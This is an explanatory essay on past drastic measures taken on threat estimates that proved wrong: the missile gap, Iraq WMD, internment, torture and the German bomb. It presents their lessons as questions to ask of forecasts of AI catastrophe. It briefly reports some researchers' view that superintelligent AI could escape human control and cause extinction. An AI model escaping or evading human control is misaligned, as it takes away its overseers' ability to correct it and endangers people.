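# Drastic action on urgent threat estimates that proved wrong, and what it teaches about AI catastrophe forecasts

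## The question, the terms and the cases

Governments have gone to war, locked up their own citizens, brutalised prisoners and built new classes of weapon because officials or scientists judged that a catastrophe was close and that ordinary means would not stop it. In several cases the danger turned out to be absent, much smaller than stated or already past. Historians, official commissions and some of the agencies that made the mistakes have since documented much of what people believed at the time, what evidence they had and what they did.

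Decisions about drastic action tend to look alike to the people making them. An adviser tells a president, legislator or voter that disaster is near and only an extraordinary measure will prevent it. Some of the evidence is secret or technical, and the person deciding cannot check it. Waiting feels reckless because proof may arrive only with the disaster, but acting also does harm, often to people who have done nothing wrong.

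### The terms

A *threat estimate* is a judgement, made before the facts are known, of how likely, how near and how large a danger is. In October 2002, for instance, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. They did so in a *National Intelligence Estimate* (NIE), a joint written assessment that records any dissents. In a 1960 NIE, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready to launch in mid-1961. The Army and Navy members recorded their view that the number would be near the bottom of that range.

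A *drastic measure* is an action that a government would refuse in ordinary times because it breaks a rule, harms many people or is hard to undo. In 1942, for example, the United States began forcing 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes and into camps without due process. According to the National Archives' teaching site DocsTeach, nearly 70,000 of them were American citizens.

A *false alarm* is a warning of a threat that did not exist or was far smaller than stated. A *missed threat* is a real danger that nobody warned of, or that nobody acted on despite a warning. Both happened with Iraq. The *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, the presidential inquiry into the 2002 estimate, reports that in November 1990 US analysts thought an Iraqi nuclear weapon unlikely before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that the programme had been much closer to success than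 almost anyone had expected. That surprise influenced their work for a decade and helped to produce the false alarm of 2002. People disagree about which error is worse. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, considered missing a threat an expected failing of intelligence services, and found going to war over a threat that did not exist much more disturbing.

The most important distinction here is between an estimate that was wrong in hindsight and one that was unreasonable at the time. An estimate was wrong in hindsight if it turned out to be false. It was unreasonable at the time if the evidence available then did not support it, or did not support the confidence with which its makers stated it. Judging whether an estimate was unreasonable means setting the outcome aside, reconstructing the evidence its makers had, and asking whether a careful person could have reached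 the same conclusion.

The missile gap was the mistaken American belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in ICBMs. The belief may still have been reasonable. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, called the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Both are retired CIA analysts and the CIA published their study, so the verdict is hardly neutral. It has some support, though, because the Soviet Union was nearly closed to foreign observers and had just tested an ICBM.

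It is much harder to say the same of the case that General John DeWitt, the Army commander on the West Coast, made in February 1942 for removing everyone of Japanese descent. DeWitt wrote that the absence of any sabotage so far was "a disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would come. The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which Congress set up in 1980 to investigate, was especially scornful of this passage in its report, *Personal Justice Denied*. By DeWitt's reasoning, both sabotage and its absence proved the danger, so nothing could have counted against his claim, and anyone could have seen that in 1942 without knowing how the war would end.

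An estimate can also start out reasonable and become unreasonable. The WMD Commission accepted that it was "not unreasonable" to start from the hypothesis that Saddam Hussein still had hidden weapons, given Iraq's record of using and concealing them. It criticized analysts for letting the hypothesis turn into a presumption, until they wanted evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons and took contrary information as a sign of concealment. Conversely, a forecast can come true without good grounds, and its success is then a poor reason to trust the forecaster next time.

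An *imminent* threat is so near that there is no time to wait for more evidence or try milder measures. The stock example is a bomb with its timer running. The word matters because people who would otherwise refuse a measure may accept it when there seems to be no time for anything else. The Intercept (2014) reported that in November 2001 CIA lawyers suggested the agency could defend torture as necessary to prevent "imminent, significant, physical harm".

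A *pre-emptive attack* hits an enemy who seems about to attack. Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967 is the usual example, though historians dispute whether Egypt meant to start a war. A *preventive war* is started to stop a danger that the attacker expects to grow. With respect to nuclear weapons, the 2003 invasion of Iraq was preventive, because Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before 2007 to 2009 even according to the mistaken National Intelligence Estimate (NIE).

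### Five cases

All five decisions below were American, probably partly because the United States has declassified so much. Investigators largely agree on their findings about internment, the missile gap and Iraq, but the other two cases are still in dispute. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, concluded that Germany never started a bomb programme. The historian Mark Walker, their main opponent, thinks whether Germany started one depends on what counts as trying, although both sides agree that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

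*Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (Feinstein, 2014) reported to the Senate that the CIA's coercive interrogation methods had not produced the vital, otherwise unavailable intelligence that the agency claimed. The Senate Intelligence Committee had approved these findings by nine votes to six. George Tenet, who directed the CIA in 2001, replied in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Senate report* (2014) that the programme had prevented mass-casualty attacks and saved thousands of American lives.

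| Case | The claim | The measure | What investigators later found |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–45 | Germany might be the first to build an atomic bomb | The United States built one itself in the Manhattan Project, at a cost of about $2 billion | Germany never began a bomb programme, in the view of Popp and colleagues |
| Japanese American internment, 1942–45 | People of Japanese descent on the West Coast might spy or commit sabotage | The Army removed all of them from the coast, and most went to guarded camps | The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians found no security or military threat from them |
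| Missile gap, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs, far more than the United States | Washington began or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once | The gap favoured the United States, according to Bird and Bird |
| Interrogation after 11 September 2001 | More mass attacks were coming, and prisoners knew how to stop them | The CIA held at least 119 people in secret abroad and used coercion in interrogations | None of 20 successes that the CIA credited to coercion held up, Feinstein reported; Tenet disagrees |
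| Iraq, 2002–03 | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme | The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 | The WMD Commission judged the claims wrong: searchers found no significant stockpiles and no nuclear programme after 1991 |

These estimates failed in quite different ways, and a safeguard against one kind of failure may do nothing about another.

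The German atomic bomb that Allied scientists feared never existed, but it was possible. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany would have had a minor chance of making a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun an all-out effort by about the middle of 1940. The Allied fear also strongly influenced what followed. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it difficult to imagine the US government investing so much in so futuristic a weapon without credible reports of German work on uranium.

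The government justified internment as a "military necessity", contrary to the evidence. The inquiry found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by any identifiable Japanese American or resident Japanese alien on the West Coast. Officials dealt far more selectively with German and Italian nationals, which suggests that something other than evidence of danger drove internment.

In the missile gap debate, people treated an estimate of what the Soviet Union could build as a prediction of what it would build. The CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) discusses the dates by which the Soviet Union *could* have its first working ICBMs and *could* have 500 of them. Politicians and commentators compared such figures with the number of missiles the United States actually planned to deploy. The estimators made a similar mistake. A 1968 review in the CIA's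 *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) traced their overestimates to their expecting a much faster build-up than Soviet leaders had probably authorised.

After September 2001 the enemy was real and had just killed about 3,000 people. But nobody has documented a case of the scenario used to justify coercion, in which a prisoner knows of an attack only hours away and will talk only under force. Feinstein told the Senate that the committee had never found an example. Tenet's phrase "It was a ticking time bomb every day" conveys how the period felt to the people in charge, but it doesn't identify a specific attack.

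In the case of Iraq, the sources were too weak to support the claims officials based on them. Nearly all the reporting on mobile biological-weapons plants came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up, and intelligence leaders did not pass on their doubts about him before the war. According to the Arms Control Association, the inquiry told the president that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements.

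These episodes are famous because the alarm proved wrong, so drawing lessons from them alone risks *selection bias*, the error that comes from picking cases for how they turned out. Someone who studied only warnings that came true would learn the opposite lesson. One such warning came from the same CIA director, Tenet. Feinstein recalls in her foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) that in the summer of 2001 he warned of a possible major terrorist attack on the United States but could not give a time, place or method.

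### Four attitudes

People who face such a warning usually lean towards one of four views, and each has something to be said for it.

Some would act early because a country can regret a false alarm, pay compensation and carry on, but may not recover from a catastrophe it failed to prevent. On this view, demanding proof means waiting for the disaster. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, as saying that until there was "positive knowledge to the contrary", the Americans had to assume a full German effort, and that any other assumption would have been "unsound and dangerous". Brookings' *Senate interrogation report distorts the CIA's success at foiling terrorist plots* defends the CIA programme in the same spirit, and its writer remembers "a clock ticking on the next plot". People who hold this view expect to be wrong fairly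 often and think the harm of false alarms is worth accepting, so their case weakens as the measures become more harmful.

Others would hold back, because alarms are often false and the people who raise them have fears and interests like anyone else. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) warned US policymakers of the biases that make people see threats where there are none. It accepted that some crash programmes to build new weapons were justified, but called for vigorous intelligence-gathering and sober assessment first. That advice rests on the *value of information*, which is how much a decision improves, on average, if one first runs a test or waits for evidence. Satellite photographs of the Soviet Union had great value of this kind in 1961, because they helped to lower the estimate of Soviet launchers from 140–200 to 10–25, a change big enough to reshape US defence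 purchases. Sometimes, though, there is no time for a test.

A third group holds that some acts are wrong whatever the estimate. The UN Convention against Torture, which Feinstein quoted to the Senate, allows "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war and public emergency, as a justification for torture. Defenders of the ban argue that frightened people always believe their emergency is exceptional, so a ban with an exception for emergencies would fail whenever it was needed. Their argument does not, strictly, depend on whether torture works, but they have to accept the consequences if a real ticking bomb ever turns up.

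The remaining view is that a government may act, but only under limits it set beforehand. In the foreword, Feinstein wrote that a national crisis is precisely when a government must submit its decisions to internal and external review. One such limit is a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress attached one to several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, but later made most of those powers permanent. The exclusion of Japanese Americans had no end date. The War Department's leaders concluded by spring 1943 that military needs no longer justified keeping loyal people off the West Coast, but the exclusion lasted until December 1944.

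### The questions, in order

Forecasts of AI catastrophe raise these disputes again. Some AI researchers think *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, may arrive within years and escape human control, which could cause human extinction. Some of them therefore want an *AI halt*, a ban or pause on developing AI beyond a set level, imposed by one government or by treaty, and a few would back it with force.

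Whoever has to order, support or judge a drastic measure, against this danger or any other, can put nine questions to it, roughly in this order:

1. How firm is the estimate? The missile gap shows how a range of possibilities can harden into a number.
2. What does the evidence rest on, and can anyone test it before acting? In Iraq much of it came from sources that would not have survived a check.
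3. Does the evidence concern the people who will bear the measure? For Japanese Americans it did not.
4. Is this the only measure that would work? The ticking-bomb argument assumes so.
5. If the measure is an attack, does striking first work? Past attacks on feared weapons programmes give some idea.
6. How often are warnings of this kind wrong? Missed threats belong in the count along with false alarms.
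7. How does the possible catastrophe weigh against the harm of acting?
8. What limits should be in place before the measure starts?
9. Has the threat gone, and will anyone stop the measure if it has? Work on the American atomic bomb continued after the German danger had passed.

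## How firm is the estimate? The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials spent the next four years trying to estimate how many of these missiles the Soviets had and would soon have. Their estimates for mid-1961 ranged from a few to several hundred. According to a CIA history in Bird and Bird, the true figure was four launchers. Most of the estimates are now public, including the dissenting footnotes, so anyone can check how much evidence supported each figure and what people left out when they repeated it.

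### Reading an estimate

People who repeat an estimate usually keep one number and forget the rest, including the range and the date, which anyone acting on the estimate needs. A forecast of 140 to 200 missiles may support different decisions at its two ends, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* warns that people can stress whichever end suits their politics. A forecast for 1961 made in 1957 also deserves much less weight than one made in 1960.

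Assumptions are harder to spot. The most important one here concerns whether the figure describes what the other side *could* do or what it *probably will* do, which depends on its intentions. Confidence depends on how much direct evidence there is, and a narrow range can hide the lack of it. Finally, a dissent shows that people with the same evidence reached a different answer, and the dissenter's reasons are often more useful than their number.

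### Ten missiles, then five hundred

The CIA history dates the controversy from the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), an estimate that the intelligence agencies approved on 10 December 1957. The agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably have up to 10 prototype ICBMs with trained units some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years later. A CIA briefing paper from the next day, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), gives the previous date for a first capability as 1960–61, about two years later than the new one.

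They did so on the evidence of four launches from a new test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, two of which had carried satellites. The analysts knew the range and accuracy of the other two rockets only from Soviet statements and the length of the test range. They had no direct evidence of launch sites and did not know which factories, if any, the Soviet Union had assigned to the missile. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought that the ICBM test programme had not begun and that the first two launches were rehearsals for the satellite launches.

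The figure of 500 missiles came from a feasibility exercise. The drafters picked it "arbitrarily" and asked whether the Soviet economy could bear such a programme. They estimated that 50 trains carrying ten missiles each, or 50 fixed sites, would cost between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion. They also allowed for about 25,000 men in the launch crews and for factories producing 40 missiles a month. They concluded that the Soviet Union could afford it, but added that they had no evidence it was planning anything of the kind.

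That last caveat was on page 22. On page 1 the agencies said they believed the Soviet Union *would* seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible, and a footnote there defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. The conclusions also circulated separately, without the discussion. An official who read only those pages could reasonably have concluded that the Soviet goal was 500 missiles.

The number may have come from the *bomber gap*, a false alarm of the mid-1950s, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new long-range Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They then estimated the factory's floor space, assumed that it built planes in batches of ten and that a second factory would follow, and forecast some 500 bombers within four or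 five years. They also believed that the Soviet Union meant to attack a long list of American targets, which would require about 500 bombers, and this match seemed to confirm the forecast.

CIA economists under Edward Proctor checked how many bombers the Soviet factory built per batch. In photographs of the planes, the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building in batches of five, which would halve its estimated output. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. After Sputnik, the agencies dropped the big bomber forecast but kept the assumption behind it, that Moscow wanted a large force aimed at the United States. In Kaplan's account, Air Force Intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. The drafters themselves called the number arbitrary, which is consistent with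 that account.

### The estimates from 1958 to 1960

By August 1958 the agencies had pushed back their date for the first ten Soviet missiles to 1959. They now judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which prints the estimate, notes in a footnote that both figures measured capacity and did not represent probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles. The agencies still had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy the missile.

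Meanwhile, Soviet tests had slowed down. The CIA had counted only six ICBM firings by that summer. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas ICBM, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that his staff must be missing some, because a country about to field 100 missiles would have fired far more than six. An interagency committee looked for the missing tests and found none. By Lanphier's reasoning, if the count of six was right, the forecast was wrong. The CIA took more than a year to act on that. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, which compared the 1957 and 1958 estimates for the White House, reported that the agencies admitted Soviet progress was slower than they had expected but still kept their forecast of ten missiles for 1959.

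In February 1960 the agencies changed their method and tried to estimate the probable Soviet programme. They had almost no direct evidence of deployment, so they relied partly on estimating how many missiles Soviet planners would want, based chiefly on the number needed to cripple the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force. This gave the 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. The head of Air Force Intelligence, Major General James Walsh, accepted the upper part of that range, but he thought Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not stop at deterrence. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* gives his forecast for mid-1963 as 640 launchers and the majority's as 350 to 450. The actual figure was 91. Walsh and the majority had the same test evidence, and nearly all of the difference between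 their forecasts came from their beliefs about Soviet aims.

The agencies could not agree on even a wide range that August, so they drew up three illustrative programmes and let each member choose one. For mid-1963, the CIA's director chose the one with 400 launchers, the Air Force the one with 700, and the Army and Navy the one with 200. The agencies acknowledged that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site apart from the test range at Tyuratam. An interagency group had examined about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only Tyuratam. Roland Inlow of the CIA had calculated that a 500-missile programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, whose activity should have been very hard to hide.

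The Army's intelligence chief drew the conclusion in a footnote, which appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. He wrote that much of the evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". According to Kaplan, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy seriously, partly because both services competed with the Air Force for money and a small Soviet missile force suited them. It did suit them, but the argument about negative evidence was sound, and anyone could have checked it without trusting the people who made it.

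The table shows successive forecasts for mid-1961. The August 1960 figures come from a memorandum written the following May, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Main or CIA figure for launchers in mid-1961 | Other views |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Army and Navy about 140; Air Force 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | Army and Navy 50; Air Force 200 |
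| June 1961 | 50–100 | Army and Navy "a few"; Air Force at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Air Force about 50 |
| Later count | 4 | |

Even in June 1961, when the date being estimated had arrived, the low end of the agencies' range was more than ten times the true figure. The CIA (1961) explained the weakness in an annex. Analysts could count bombers from good information about production and units, but for missiles they relied much more on indirect evidence and their knowledge of Soviet military thinking, and the trends were "at best only dimly seen".

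### How "could" became "will"

A military planner may reasonably want an estimate of the worst an opponent could do, because a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build factories. But a large industrial state could do many things, and an estimate of its capability to do one of them, with no probability attached, gives little idea of what to expect.

Public debate soon lost the distinction between what the Soviet Union could do and what it intended to do. Neil McElroy, the Defense Secretary, testified in 1959 that the Soviet Union "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future". A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now considered Soviet intentions rather than capabilities. Senator Lyndon Johnson called Dulles before two committees in January 1960 and demanded to know "why the yardstick for measuring this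 threat was changed". Dulles answered that the CIA had better evidence about Soviet programming decisions. Many Democrats remained convinced that the administration was deluded or hiding the danger. The new method was better, but it looked like a trick to people who had taken the old figures for forecasts.

British intelligence provides something close to a controlled comparison, because its analysts worked from very similar and sometimes identical raw material. Their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were closer to the truth than American estimates. The two countries' analysts differed mainly in their assumptions, which mattered a great deal when there was hardly any direct evidence about deployment. A degree of conservatism in both intelligence establishments also affected the estimates. However, the British did relatively poorly for most of the period on medium- and intermediate-range missiles,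 the kind that could reach Britain from Soviet territory.

The Americans had more success estimating those shorter-range weapons, which they had plenty of chances to observe. By late 1957 they had counted at least 300 test firings of short- and medium-range missiles, including about 100 of a type that could fly 700 nautical miles. In September 1961 new intelligence strongly supported their estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers. So the British had probably made a better assumption about ICBMs without having a better method.

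### What the belief licensed

A panel of outside experts sent President Eisenhower the Gaither Report in November 1957, a month after Sputnik. It warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy SAC's bombers on the ground, and urged tens of billions of dollars of extra spending on missiles and fallout shelters. Eisenhower resisted much of this. When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, he asked his aide Andrew Goodpaster to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him more confident in resisting. Even so, *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* reported around the start of 1958 that the Pentagon had accelerated every ballistic missile programme except Titan.

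The Air Force also dispersed its bombers and began keeping some of them in the air. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force, had been pressing for this kind of protection. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined RAND in the summer of 1958 and worked seventy-hour weeks that summer. He wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that his colleagues felt they were "in the most literal sense working to save the world". Neither he nor the other youngest member of the department joined RAND's generous pension plan, because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

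RAND's strategists were able people with access to secret estimates, but those estimates misled them. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending National Intelligence Estimates to contractors, so RAND got its figures from the Air Force and, at times, from SAC, whose figures were higher still. The strategists tried to be careful by running their calculations with only 150 or 250 attacking missiles instead of 500. Kaplan writes that they did not know some agencies were predicting only 50.

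Senators had the same trouble. Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, took his figures from Air Force sources, and other Democrats took theirs from Symington. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 campaign and won the presidency by just over 100,000 votes, though nobody can show that the issue decided the election. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare mattered more for helping to establish patterns in the arms race that lasted through the Cold War and beyond.

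### Looking almost everywhere

Ruling out a hidden missile force requires looking at nearly every place where it might be. The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters, photographed the test ranges well but reached few of the areas where the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower halted the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly because he hoped for an arms agreement. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, which was on its way to photograph suspected ICBM complexes, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

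In August 1960 a Corona reconnaissance satellite worked properly for the first time, on the fourteenth attempt, and brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. By the summer of 1961, Corona photographs had shown that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites or were only starting construction.

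In April 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began meeting British and American officers. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing about a force that barely existed. The CIA would not base its estimate on his word alone, but his account made it easier to believe that the satellites were finding few missiles because there were few to find.

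Analysts also concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a handful of their first ICBMs and wait for a smaller successor. The first model was reliable but clumsy as a weapon, with fuel that its crews could not leave in the tanks for long. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) prints the September estimate that followed, which put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies stated there that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the real number fell within that range.

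Ellsberg remembers that estimate as giving exactly four missiles at one site, Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. The count of four came later, and the agencies' estimates at the time were higher. But he was right that if Soviet leaders had planned to disarm the United States by surprise, 1959 to 1962 was their best chance, and they had not built the missiles to do it.

### After the gap closed

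On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave a speech, influenced by Ellsberg, that made clear the United States knew it was ahead. Bird and Bird credit the new estimate with exposing Khrushchev's deception as the Berlin crisis was reaching its peak. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days before the speech, and Ellsberg later thought the public humiliation may have helped push him towards putting missiles in Cuba the following year, which is plausible but hard to prove. The Soviet Union also exploded the largest nuclear bomb in history nine days after the speech, but Khrushchev had announced that test before Gilpatric spoke.

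The American build-up continued, reaching 1,054 land-based ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles by 1968, according to a government planning paper in the National Security Archive. Robert McNamara, who became Defense Secretary in 1961, gave the official reasoning in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). He said that the Soviet force had been very small, but that the Soviet Union had the industry to enlarge it, and that because Washington could not be sure of Soviet intentions, it had to insure itself by building more Minuteman and Polaris missiles. He conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known Soviet plans better, and that the later Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

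This repeated the reasoning of 1957. The satellites had corrected the count of existing missiles, but the possibility that the Soviet Union could build many more was still enough to justify the programme. That worry had some basis, because the Soviet Union was developing a successor missile. Budgets, contracts and campaign promises also favoured continuing the programme. Governments often continue a drastic measure after its first justification has gone, as the United States had done with the atomic bomb.

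### Did the estimates cause the scare?

Howard Stoertz, who had helped to prepare the estimates, defended the agency in a 1968 paper that the CIA has since released. He argued that the estimates contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it". He blamed the surge in Soviet rocketry in 1957 and the public habit of comparing Soviet capabilities with American plans. The agencies had made no such comparisons and had not published their figures.

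The timing supports him about the first alarm, because Sputnik and the Gaither Report both came before the December estimate. Khrushchev also tried to frighten people, and some of the highest numbers came from Air Force partisans who thought the CIA's were too low.

The defence is much weaker for 1959 and 1960. Secrecy is a poor excuse, because Defense Secretaries testified from the estimates and, as Stoertz admitted, the estimates' conclusions sometimes reached the public. Mostly the footnotes stayed secret, so the public got the numbers without the warnings. In June 1959 CIA analysts also accepted Khrushchev's claim that mass production of missiles had begun as fact. Stoertz wrote that the estimators intended "relatively gradual adjustments" after 1957, and that the forecast of 140 to 200 was still largely in place when Americans voted in 1960.

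Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimates, drafted a note in February 1961 admitting that the evidence on production and deployment was so "fragmentary and equivocal" that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers. They included numbers because they felt the threat was too grave to omit them. They were probably right that planners would otherwise have used someone else's number, most likely the Air Force's. But they could have given a range wide enough to reflect their uncertainty. The range they sent to the president started at 140 launchers by mid-1961, although the evidence available in early 1960 was consistent with only a handful.

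## What does the evidence rest on, and can it be tested first? Iraq, 2002 to 2003

Estimates of Soviet missiles rested on almost no direct evidence of deployment. The US agencies that assessed Iraq in 2002 seemed to have much more: metal tubes, defectors, satellite photographs, documents about a uranium sale and a long record of Iraqi lies to UN inspectors. Most of this evidence proved unreliable when someone traced it to its source, as officials had already found with some of it before the invasion.

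Anyone who has to act on a body of evidence like this can run four checks:

- Trace each important claim back to the person, document or object behind it.
- Ask whether the sources are independent, because ten reports from one informant are worth little more than one.
- Ask what one would see if the claim were false. Evidence that would look the same either way tells one nothing.
- Ask whether a test is available before acting, and which result would change the decision.

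Congress asked for the National Intelligence Estimate in September 2002, during the debate about war. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report, the agencies had never written one on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and they finished this one within weeks. In the declassified parts, reprinted in the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, they stated "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They also wrote that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes and had little on the chemical stockpile. Their confidence must therefore have come mostly from inference.

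### The aluminium tubes

In December 2000 the agencies still judged that Iraq had taken no major steps to restart its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission found that they began to change their minds in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium for bombs. Specialists at the Department of Energy, the government's main centre of nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and probably meant for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket. The tubes' size and alloy exactly matched those used in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

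Much of what the CIA saw would also be expected if the tubes were for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau, whose dissent appears in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), cited the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis tested the tubes and their unusually careless security as further evidence against a nuclear use. The CIA's best evidence was the tight manufacturing tolerances, which seemed excessive for a rocket. The Army's specialists on conventional weapons supported the CIA, calling the tubes a poor choice for rocket bodies. After the war the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, learned that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications in the hope of making the rockets more accurate, and partly because they feared their boss.

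When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable "cover story". It also told policymakers that all the agencies agreed the tubes *could* work in centrifuges. This was true, but as with the Soviet missiles, it was weak evidence of what the other side was doing.

All the agencies except the State Department's bureau agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but they were divided over the most important evidence, the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes and relied on other signs, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The other agencies gave those reports no significant weight. Most of the other items cited, such as magnets and machine tools, also had ordinary uses. The State Department's analysts came closest to the truth, though they still believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to gain nuclear capabilities.

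### Curveball and the uranium papers

*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reported that after UN inspectors left in 1998, the United States had no human source in Iraq who knew the suspected weapons programmes, and relied instead on defectors and foreign intelligence services. German intelligence questioned an Iraqi refugee in Germany, known as Curveball, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports of his claims about mobile biological-weapons plants without vetting him. CIA analysts trusted him too much because his stories matched what they already believed. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had invented them to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

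The agencies also used a second fabricator. They had officially discredited him but had no system for recalling a bad source's reports, so his claims still got into the NIE. In February 2003, almost a year after his exposure, his claims also appeared in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council. The president's daily intelligence briefing added to the problem because it carried short articles under striking headlines, and a series of items from one source could look like confirmation.

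The evidence about uranium rested partly on documents describing a sale by Niger. State Department analysts suspected by October 2002 that the papers were not genuine, but the CIA was slow to obtain and examine them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, eventually compared their format, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government. Its report, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, concluded that they were not authentic, and the CIA agreed four days later. American officials could have done much the same check months earlier.

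### Missing proof

Iraq maintained that it had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but it had done so without inspectors present and could not prove it. The UN therefore kept long lists of items "unaccounted for". American analysts tended to assume that Iraq still had these items. They inferred from gaps in the accounts that Iraq was hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles, and the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the public version of the estimate, states that such gaps "strongly suggest" a chemical stockpile. But weapons that Iraq had destroyed without keeping records would leave the same gaps as hidden weapons.

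Before the war, Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, the UN commission inspecting Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Security Council that an Iraqi document suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned that one could not conclude the agent existed, but could not rule it out either (Blix 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council*).

Ambiguous sightings had the same problem. Largely because tanker trucks had appeared at suspected depots, the agencies believed that Iraq had added to its chemical stockpile within the past year. The trucks might have been there to decontaminate spills of chemical agent or put out fires. Powell showed the Council satellite pictures of one such site. Blix replied that Iraq had declared the site, that the pictures were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a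 routine activity".

### What Congress and the public read

The CIA published its unclassified paper on 4 October 2002, a week before Congress voted to authorise force. In the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared it with the declassified parts of the secret estimate.

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
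| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
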